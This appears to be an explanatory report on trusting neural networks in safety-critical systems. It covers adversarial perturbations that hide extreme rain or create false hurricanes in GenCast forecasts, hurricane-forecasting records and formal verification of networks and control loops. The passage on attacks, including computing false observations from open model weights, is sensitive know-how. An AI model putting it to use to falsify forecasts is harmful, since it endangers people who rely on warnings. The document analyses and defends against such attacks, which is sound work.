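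The most useful follow-up to Imgrund and colleagues is *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026), a study of whether small, realistic changes to the atmosphere could reduce extreme rain. For comparison, the researchers ran Imgrund's attack on all 219 extreme rain events in their 2022 data. They let it alter only temperature and wind, and only in one of GenCast's two input states, but it still removed 95% of the predicted rain in the target regions.

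Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy local rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In some cases, including one in India and one in Mozambique, the forecast rain almost vanished without any increase nearby. Imgrund and colleagues had described the false forecast for Cyclone Amphan as plausible, with the storm raining itself out over the ocean. Ueyama's evidence covers many more events and suggests that the attack usually exploits errors in GenCast rather than real weather processes.

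Ueyama and colleagues also gave the altered data to GraphCast. In their examples, the attack reduced GraphCast's rain forecast in India and Brazil, but not enough in Japan. A second learned model may therefore reveal a false forecast, though not reliably. A physics-based model would be a more independent check, and ECMWF already runs one alongside its learned model. Imgrund and colleagues object that forecasters who consult the second model only when the first predicts a disaster will never discover one that the attack has hidden. They also point out that a disagreement between the models is weak evidence of a false forecast, because the learned model is often right. Always running both models would solve the first problem but not the second.

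### Is this only chaos?

The atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in its state grow until two nearly identical days lead to different weather. Even a perfect model would therefore be sensitive to small changes in its starting data, so this sensitivity does not necessarily mean that a forecast is faulty.

Since the 1990s, meteorologists have deliberately searched for the most harmful small errors by computing *singular vectors*, the patterns of error that grow fastest from a given starting state. They use these patterns to create ensembles of forecasts. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, found such patterns in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and judged them meteorologically meaningful. The method is closely related to Imgrund's attack, which relies on backpropagation, the procedure that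 computes how a neural network's output depends on its inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that the traditional calculation of a physics-based model's sensitivity is equivalent to backpropagation.

Learned weather models are less sensitive than physics-based ones to tiny errors. In a physics-based model, tiny errors grow very quickly in small, fast processes such as thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so improving the starting data brings less and less benefit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this the real *butterfly effect*. They found it in two physics-based models but in none of the learned models they tested, in which errors of every size grew at about the same exponential rate. The learned models were still chaotic, and both kinds behaved similarly for larger starting errors.

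Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from widely spaced values of the slow variables had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on everything had one, or something close to it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps responded more strongly to tiny errors but was useful for only 2.0 days. (The one-hour version also has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, so its own approximation errors may explain part of the loss.)

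The missing butterfly effect may matter little for everyday forecasts, because ordinary observation errors are much larger than a butterfly's wingbeat. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) supports this, although its comparison used only one starting date. In four learned ensembles, differences in wind at scales of about 4,000 kilometres and above grew much as they did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At about 400 kilometres, one of the four, NeuralGCM, started with too little spread, and its spread remained too small.

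Chaos alone seems a poor explanation for the attack on GenCast. Winkler and Denhard cite a finding that adding singular vectors to the starting errors of a physics-based forecast shortens its useful range by about a day. Imgrund's much smaller changes, about 7% as large as the existing error, produced hurricane-strength winds within two days. The comparison is rough because singular vectors maximise the overall growth of errors, while an attacker targets one quantity in one place.

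A better test would be to start a physics-based model from the same altered data. If the false hurricane appeared there too, the attack would have exploited a real instability of the atmosphere. Ueyama and colleagues considered this test but did not run it. They explain that physics-based models need starting states in which quantities such as wind and pressure are in balance. Changes that break this balance may quickly die out, which would help protect such a model from this kind of attack.

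### The hurricane record

Under ordinary conditions, the best machine-learning model has an excellent record. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other publicly available model. It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the second season in a row. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model's accuracy can give an extra day of warning.

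Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, in north-western Florida, in early October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted landfall much further west, towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right area from the start. Results from two seasons across several ocean basins are much stronger evidence than one storm, which could be luck. Delaying such a model because of a hypothetical attack could cost lives.

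Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models until forecasters can fully trust the data sources. This seems too strict for hurricane warnings, because forecasters at the National Hurricane Center compare several models before issuing an official forecast. The recommendation is more reasonable for a system that uses a single learned forecast to schedule power stations automatically, because people might not notice a false forecast in time.

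The record contains no known attacks, so it can't show how the model would respond to one. It also provides little evidence about events beyond anything in the training data, because it contains few of them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list such unprecedented extremes among the known weaknesses of learned weather models. One model's success also doesn't show that others will succeed. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns that learned hurricane models differ widely.

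In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it was making its cyclone model open source. Outside researchers can now look for its weaknesses before someone exploits them, but an attacker can use the same weights to compute false observations.

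## What can be proved about a trained network on its own?

Searches for harmful inputs, like those on grid and weather models, can show that a network fails, but cannot prove that it never does. Formal verification can prove this for a precisely specified set of inputs, if the network is not too large. It treats the trained network as a fixed formula and derives limits on the output that hold for every input in the set.

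### The property to prove

Suppose a classifier computes two scores for a grid state, y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe", and chooses the label with the higher score. Let x* be a list of n measurements that it labels safe. A *local robustness* specification then requires

y₁(x) > y₂(x) for every x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε, for i = 1, …, n.

This means the label stays "safe" as long as no measurement changes by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a box around x*, and a different state needs its own proof.

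A program that checks such specifications is called a *verifier*. It proves the property, disproves it by finding an input that violates it (a *counterexample*), or returns "unknown", usually because time ran out. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. A *complete* verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time.

### Exact answers from integer programming

A ReLU network is linear once we know which units are on. The exact method therefore gives each unit a variable r that can only be 1 (on) or 0 (off). Let z be the unit's input, a its output, and z_min < 0 < z_max the limits on z within the box. Four linear constraints describe the unit:

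a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z_max·r, a ≤ z − z_min(1 − r).

If r = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, so a = z, since a ≥ z. If r = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0. A standard solver for *mixed-integer programs* (optimisation problems with some whole-number variables) then finds the smallest value of y₁ − y₂ in the box. If this value is positive, no permitted change can alter the label. Otherwise, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

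Units that stay on or stay off throughout the box need no such variable. Each remaining unit can double the number of cases, although the solver usually rules out many of them at once.

### Bounds and splitting

*Bound propagation* is faster but less exact. In its simplest form, it passes an interval through the network layer by layer. Take the one-variable plant with its two-unit controller, and let x lie between −1 and 1. The next deviation is

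1.2x − 0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x).

Both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the command lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two intervals puts the next deviation within ±1.9. This bound is correct but useless, because it does not rule out that the deviation grows. The calculation allows a command of +0.7 at x = 1, where the real command is −0.7.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 lies above max(0, z), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. To find an upper limit on the next deviation, we use the lower line for the unit with the negative weight and the upper line for the other. With α = ½ this gives

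1.2x − 0.7(x/2) + 0.7(1 − x)/2 = 0.5x + 0.35,

which is at most 0.85. By symmetry, the lower limit is −0.85. This proves that a deviation of 1 shrinks, but not that it halves.

*Branch and bound* closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into smaller cases. Splitting at zero determines which unit is on in each half, as in the earlier proof by cases. The next deviation is then exactly 0.5x in both halves, which gives the exact limit of ±0.5.

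| Method | Limit on the next deviation |
|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.9 |
| Intervals, split at zero | ±1.2 |
| Intervals on 20 equal pieces | ±0.57 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | ±1.2 |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ | ±0.85 |
| Linear bounds, α = ½, split at zero | ±0.5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | ±0.5 |

The last row shows that a good choice of slope can make splitting unnecessary. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, searches for good slopes automatically. In deep networks even the best slopes usually leave a gap, so the verifier also splits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the program first looks for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds on the whole box, and finally splits whatever remains undecided. One pass of linear bounds takes about as much computation as the network's gradient, and a graphics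 processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs once would create 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, so verifiers usually split on whether a particular unit is on or off when a network has many inputs.

### Collision avoidance in the air

The standard test case for verifiers is a set of 45 neural networks that researchers built as a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, five inputs that describe the encounter, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

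In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, an early verifier, to try to prove ten properties of these networks. One property forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

The same properties are now part of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each in under two minutes and most in a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. A network breaks a refuted property in at least one encounter, but that encounter may not be dangerous, since a property can be stricter than safety requires.

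The 2026 competition also added 50 *monotonicity* properties for these networks. Each requires an output to move in only one direction as an input rises. Four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

All these properties concern a single advisory. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on many successive advisories, and a separate competition covers such closed-loop behaviour, as Sasaki explains in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*.

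### Proofs about grid classifiers

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the exact method to power grids, as far as they knew for the first time. Their simplest classifier predicted whether a 9-bus grid would withstand losing any one of six lines. Its inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, were the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, and one uncertain load. A network with three layers of 50 units, trained on simulated operating points, reached 98.3% accuracy on test data.

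For several operating points, the researchers computed the largest box in which the label could not change, which took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. After they set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network, its accuracy fell only to 97.8%, and the average time fell to 0.3 seconds. The speedup was larger for a 400-unit network on a 162-bus grid. The solver found no answer within 50 minutes for the full network but took 22 seconds for the one with fewer weights.

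Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also measured *adversarial accuracy*, the share of test samples that the network labels correctly and for which no change of up to ε alters the label. A label should change when a state crosses the real security limit, so they calculated the correct label for every counterexample. In the thinned-out 9-bus network, 1.3% of test samples had a genuine adversarial example at ε = 1%, and 2.9% had one at ε = 10%.

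They ran the same search on the training data, added the 1,152 adversarial examples it found, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the shares with adversarial examples fell to 0.7% and 0.9%. Proof and repair can thus be combined, though these results are for one small grid.

A label can be provably stable and still be wrong. The thinned-out 9-bus network provably labels a state "safe" whenever all four inputs are below 32.7% of their range. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis estimated by dense sampling that the truly safe region ends at 31.7%. If that estimate is right, the proof implies that the network mislabels some unsafe states. On a harder 162-bus task with the full power-flow equations, their classifier called 609 of 13,944 unsafe test states safe, and better robustness would not have corrected these errors.

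Local proofs also cover very little of the input space. Boxes with ε = 1% around the 10,000 operating points of the 9-bus grid would fill at most 0.16% of its input space. The 162-bus grid has 17 inputs, and 20,000 such boxes would fill less than one part in 10²⁴ of its space. An operator could instead run the verifier on each new state. At 0.3 seconds per state, it would finish well within the five minutes between decisions, at least on a small grid.

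### Proofs inside a dispatch calculation

Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, used a verifier while choosing the generators' output. After a severe fault, generators can fall out of step with each other. A simulation of this takes from several seconds to tens of seconds, while their trained network estimates the result in under a hundredth of a second. The network predicts the index

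100 × (360° − δ)/(360° + δ),

where δ is the largest angle between any two generators after the fault. The index is positive as long as δ stays below 360°.

An optimisation program searches for the cheapest dispatch whose predicted index exceeds a safety margin. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the prediction stays acceptable for all wind, solar and demand values within ε of the forecast, and the result is used to adjust the margin for another round of optimisation. On a 500-bus model of western South Carolina, this produced verified dispatches that cost only slightly more. The certificate applies only to the network's prediction, so the real grid could still lose stability at a combination of wind and demand for which that prediction is wrong.

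### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Teams choose from a few types of rented computer that cost about the same to run. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. Its results on six groups of tasks show how much the difficulty varies.

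| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | 22,000 to 37 million | 8,112 | 66 of 72 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
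| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units fixed. The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller but contain operations such as multiplication and softmax, which are harder to enclose between straight lines. The proposers also removed the transformer tasks that simple methods could solve. These percentages therefore measure performance on selected problems and are weak evidence of the share of real networks that a verifier could handle. The networks in the table also have far fewer inputs than a weather model, which can have millions.

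The power-flow tasks are the most relevant to grids. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict solutions to the full optimal power flow problem. They attached the physical equations to each network, so that the combined model outputs how much a prediction violates a constraint. The constraints cover power balance, line flows, generator output and voltage. The verifier has to show that the violation stays below a threshold for every combination of loads within set ranges.

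α,β-CROWN proved 62 of these properties and refuted six. Proofs of this kind provide the guaranteed upper limit that was missing from Chevalier and colleagues' search for the worst line-switching decisions. But the proposers chose the thresholds partly so that a simple search would find no counterexample. A grid operator might need stricter ones.

Almost half of the competition's tasks needed no sophisticated method. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple verifier, settled 46% of all the tasks with a search for counterexamples and linear bounds, without splitting.

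Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 tasks and gave no wrong answers in the main competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the program to their instructions. It finished ahead of verifiers that university groups had developed over years, but it combines techniques that those groups had invented and published. Its success is therefore better evidence of AI's engineering skill than of new ideas in verification.

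### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and found one from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's developer reported that a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to its poor result. A false proof is much more dangerous than a bad counterexample because it looks exactly like a true proof, whereas anyone can run the network on a bad counterexample and see that it fails.

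The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the average score of anyone who is right more than 94% of the time. One entrant, SobolBox, reports properties as proved on the basis of sampling, and its developer calls these answers unsound. The ranking also counts a negative total on a group of tasks as zero, so NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 errors, 86 of them in a single group. The ranking is useful for comparing methods, but a buyer of safety software should look at the error counts first.

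A verifier's errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been better, or some of its proofs may have been wrong. It gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and because the proposers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, an incorrect "proved" on the vision transformers would probably have gone undetected.

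Two groups of tasks address this problem. *SoundnessBench* contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN made its only error on them. *SAT ReLU* contains networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the proposer already knew.

Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round almost every result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and near the boundary of a specification, this can change whether the output satisfies it.

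Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so "proved" and "refuted" could both count as correct for the same task. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the specified limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise other verifiers.

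Designers can avoid most of this trouble by proving a little more than they need, for example that y₁ exceeds y₂ by 0.01 when rounding errors are far smaller. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. A more thorough approach is to verify the program code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 pieces of neural network code with known verdicts, which can be used to test tools that do this.

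The best protection against a faulty verifier is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In the one-variable example, the next deviation is 0.5x when x is between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier has to show that it never exceeds 0.5 in that range. Multiplying the constraint x ≤ 1 by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which contradicts 0.5x > 0.5. A checker needs only the multiplier 0.5 to confirm this. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. For a whole network, the proof is a list of cases with multipliers for each one, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

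Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. Large networks remain a problem for proof assistants, the programs that mathematicians use to check proofs. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network in a proof assistant may crash the program. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring all competitors to supply proofs. This seems especially worthwhile now that an AI can write a competitive verifier, because a checked proof is equally trustworthy whoever wrote the program that found it.

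### Does verification have to take exponential time?

Exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means a counterexample is quick to check, but a fast verification method for all networks would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

The SAT ReLU tasks show why verification is hard. Each starts from a *3-SAT* problem, which involves deciding whether some choice of true or false for v variables satisfies c conditions, each on three variables. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the tasks, turns the problem into a network with v inputs and a single layer of c + 2v ReLU units. The network's specification has a counterexample exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check every such network could therefore quickly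 solve every 3-SAT problem.

Claims that verification must take exponential time relied on a further assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables v, for example like 1.1ᵛ. The networks that encode these problems are hardly larger than the problems themselves, so if the hypothesis were true, verifying some networks would take exponential time too. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm, so this argument no longer holds. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

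But verification is still NP-complete, and an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be too slow to be practical. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(v/log₂v) steps for v variables would need about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 variables.

The refutation also doesn't directly provide a better verifier. Using a 3-SAT algorithm on a network would first require translating the network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables. A straightforward translation needs at least one variable for each of the 13,000 weights in an ACAS Xu network. With the same illustrative formula, the algorithm would take about 2⁹⁵⁰ steps, far more than checking all 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

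The worst case has never reliably predicted how hard verification is in practice. Modern verifiers settle most ACAS Xu properties within seconds, and four of them solved all 100 SAT ReLU tasks in 2026. The refutation might eventually lead to better algorithms, but for now an engineer can learn more about whether a particular network is verifiable by running a verifier on it.

### Is a box of size ε the right set?

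Critics can object that a box around a measured state contains physically impossible states and leaves out many real dangers. In the earlier substation example, an attacker raised two readings by 6 megawatts so that the sums still agreed. A box with ε = 2 does not include this attack, a dead sensor, or a camera blinded by the sun. A manager who reads "verified robust" in a report could easily take it to mean more than it does.

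The objection is right about boxes, but a specification can describe other sets. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added the balance of generation and demand to theirs. In their 9-bus grid, one generator makes up any difference between the two, and they required it to stay within its limits. Without this condition, the full network appeared to accept a wind farm running at 97.4% of its maximum. That solution had zero demand, so the balancing generator would have had to absorb all the wind power, which it could not do. With the condition, the figure fell to 90.3%, close to the true limit of 92.5%.

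The balance condition also strengthened a proof, on the 162-bus grid, that the network labels every state within a certain distance of zero generation as unsafe. The condition excludes impossible states, so they no longer count as counterexamples. This increased the guaranteed distance from 59.4% to 65.2% of the input range, compared with a true value of 66.2%.

Integer programs can include any linear condition on the state directly. Bound propagation normally starts from a box, but Li and colleagues describe how to use it with such a condition. They replace "if the state meets the condition, the output is acceptable" with "the state breaks the condition or the output is acceptable", and verify the new statement over a surrounding box.

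The same methods could cover some of the attacks on grids. False readings that fit a linear model of the grid form a linear set, which an integer program can handle however large the false readings are. If an attacker fully controls any three of 210 meters, there are about 1.5 million combinations to check, each a box in which three readings vary over their whole range. Checking them all would take a lot of computation but may be feasible for a small neural network. However, many of the properties to be proved would be false, because a neural network that relies on three readings cannot give the right answer when all three are wrong.

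Other specifications come from knowledge of the equipment. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. The properties to be verified include monotonicity and robustness when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Seven verifiers settled all 62 tasks.

A specification in physical units can still be unrealistic. The *MetaRoom* tasks describe camera movements instead of pixel changes, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Other tasks use a second network to generate images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. This produces more natural changes and leaves fewer inputs for the verifier to split. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and real fog or glare may look different.

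A specification must also define the correct output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the competition's standard language for this, VNN-LIB, but any such language requires the definition to be written as a formula. Power engineers have equations for an overloaded line, so they can require that a network never classify an overloaded state as safe. Nobody has an equation for whether an image's pixels show a pedestrian, so verification of a camera network can usually show only that the output stays the same near an image that a person has already labelled.

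## What can be proved about the network and the plant together?

A network can pass every robustness check and still make a loop unsafe. The network that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, but it leaves the one-variable plant uncontrolled. A loop can also stay safe when its network fails such a check. For example, the imperfect copy of u = −0.7x is more than three times too steep near the target, yet the plant never strays far. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer explain in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that analyzing the network alone leaves out the physics through which each command changes the next input.

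A proof about the network and plant together needs equations for the plant, a set of starting states, and a requirement on the states that follow. This requirement is often easier to write than one for the network alone. For example, "the aircraft stays on the runway" is a simple condition on the aircraft's position.

### Enclosing all future states

The *reachable set* consists of every state the plant can get into from the given starting states. It is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so tools compute an enclosure, a simpler set such as a box that is certain to contain it. A tool first bounds the network's commands over the box of starting states. It then uses the plant's equations to bound the next states, draws a new box around them, and repeats both calculations from that box for each later step.

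If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the last step computed. If one does, the loop may still be safe, because the plant may never reach that part of the box.

Small inaccuracies grow quickly when the output of one step is the input of the next. Suppose the one-variable plant starts with a deviation between −1 and 1. Under u = −0.7x, the actual deviation is within ±0.001 after ten steps. Plain interval bounds multiply the width of the enclosure by 1.9 at every step, so the enclosure grows to ±613 in that time. The linear bounds with α = ½ multiply the width by 0.85, so the enclosure shrinks to ±0.2.

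Boxes cause a further problem when a plant has several variables. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45° without changing its size. A box around a square rotated by 45° must be √2 times as wide as the square, and this widening compounds at every step. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times too wide. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. They reduce it by using shapes that can tilt and bend with the set, or by cutting the starting set into many small pieces and following each one separately.

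### Functions that fall at every step

Reachable sets cover a limited time, whereas a *Lyapunov function* V gives a result for all time from a calculation about a single step. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease with each step.

For the one-variable loop, V = x² works. The next deviation is 0.5x, so the next value of V is 0.25x². V therefore loses three quarters of its value at every step, wherever the plant is, so the deviation must shrink to zero.

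Now suppose the measurement has an error e of size at most ε. The next deviation is 0.5x − 0.7e, and its size is at most 0.5|x| + 0.7ε. This bound is below |x| only when |x| is greater than 1.4ε, so V is certain to fall only outside that limit. Inside it, V may rise, but the next deviation is at most 0.7ε + 0.7ε = 1.4ε, so the deviation stays within the limit. Adding up all past errors gives the same limit, but this proof needs only one step.

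V often falls only in part of the state space. If the actuator can deliver at most 1 unit, the plant returns to its target from deviations below 5 but not from larger ones. The set of starting states from which a plant returns is its *region of attraction*, and proofs usually cover only part of it.

### Safety without a time limit

Some loops have no target to settle at. An aircraft avoiding another one only has to keep its distance. For such requirements, engineers use a *barrier certificate*, a function h that meets three conditions:

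- h is zero or positive at every permitted starting state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- Whenever h is zero or positive, it is still zero or positive one step later.

The plant starts with h at or above zero, and the last condition keeps h there at every later step. Since h is negative at every unsafe state, the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

If the plant with the limited actuator starts with a deviation of at most 3, and deviations above 4.5 are unsafe, then the function h = 16 − x² is a barrier certificate. At x = 4, where h is zero, the plant moves to 1.2 × 4 − 1 = 3.8, and from any smaller deviation it also stays below 4.

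For a plant that moves continuously, Li and colleagues replace the third condition with the requirement that h fall no faster than αh, for some positive constant α. This limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h can approach zero but never cross it.

### Checking the conditions with a network verifier

Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check all these conditions, since the formula that it bounds may contain more than a network. For a Lyapunov function, they combine the controller, the plant's equations and V into one formula,

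F(x) = V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is the share of V that the loop must remove at each step. The verifier then has to show that F is never positive over a box of states. V can itself be a neural network, which helps with plants for which nobody can guess a suitable function.

A region of attraction is rarely a box, so requiring V to fall everywhere in a box can be too strict. In the example with the limited actuator, a check over all deviations from −6 to 6 fails because V rises at x = 6. Li and colleagues therefore require only that, at every state in the box, either V is at least some level ρ, or V falls by the share κ and the next state is still in the box. With ρ = 16, the states beyond |x| = 4 pass automatically, and at all the others V falls by at least 9%. This proves that the plant returns from every deviation below 4.

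V is zero at the target and cannot fall further, and close to the target it falls too little for the bounds to confirm. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the plant ends up in that region, but not that it comes to rest. For the imperfect copy of u = −0.7x, a proof that left out deviations below 0.03 would succeed, but the plant would still oscillate between 0.024 and −0.024.

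Disturbances become extra inputs to the formula. If the loop removes a fraction κ of V at each step and a disturbance can add at most v, then V never exceeds a level ρ as long as it starts below ρ and v/κ is at most ρ. With V = |x| and measurement error as the disturbance, κ = 0.5 and v = 0.7ε, so v/κ is again 1.4ε.

A counterexample means that the proposed V or h fails at some state, but another function might still prove the same loop safe.

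### How far the tools have come

The best comparison of reachability tools is an annual competition for control loops with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The time horizons range from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a docking spacecraft. In one typical task, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake.

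Some benchmarks come in several versions, which makes 23 cases in all. The table counts the results that each tool's developers reported.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 5 | 1 | 0 |

(For immrax, the count follows the written description of an attitude-control task, which the results table marks as refuted.)

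The tools are a little weaker than these numbers suggest, because some of the proofs cover only a small part of the required starting set. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a moving cart covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as the task required, which in four variables is less than 3% of the set. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor task only for starting ranges 1% as wide in six variables, or one trillionth of the set. CORA proved the full quadrotor task in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces.

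No tool solved the docking task, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time", which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. At its nearest and fastest corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is too wide by 0.007 fails. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds, which leaves a much larger margin.

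The tools' results clearly conflicted on one task, a single pendulum. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the specification for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The immrax team assumed continuous updates and found a run that violates the specification. The network and the pendulum were the same, so a proof is valid only for the update timing it assumes.

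Progress on these tasks has been slow. The benchmarks are the same ones on which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) tested five tools in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and the results of the four returning tools are essentially unchanged. JuliaReach, however, now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum.

### The aircraft encounter

One benchmark models a closed loop in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There are nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. Every second, the network for the last advisory takes the relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated, and outputs the next advisory. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other, descending towards it, and must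 stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds.

Pilots can follow an advisory more or less firmly. The specification covers every permitted acceleration, but the tools could not handle them all at once. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead analyzed a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest. The last column of the table gives the smallest separation if the pilot starts 129 feet above the other aircraft and climbs at the greatest allowed acceleration, a third of gravity, from the first second.

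| Descent rate at the start | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Best possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved | 111 feet |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted | 105 feet |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted | 99 feet |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted | 92 feet |

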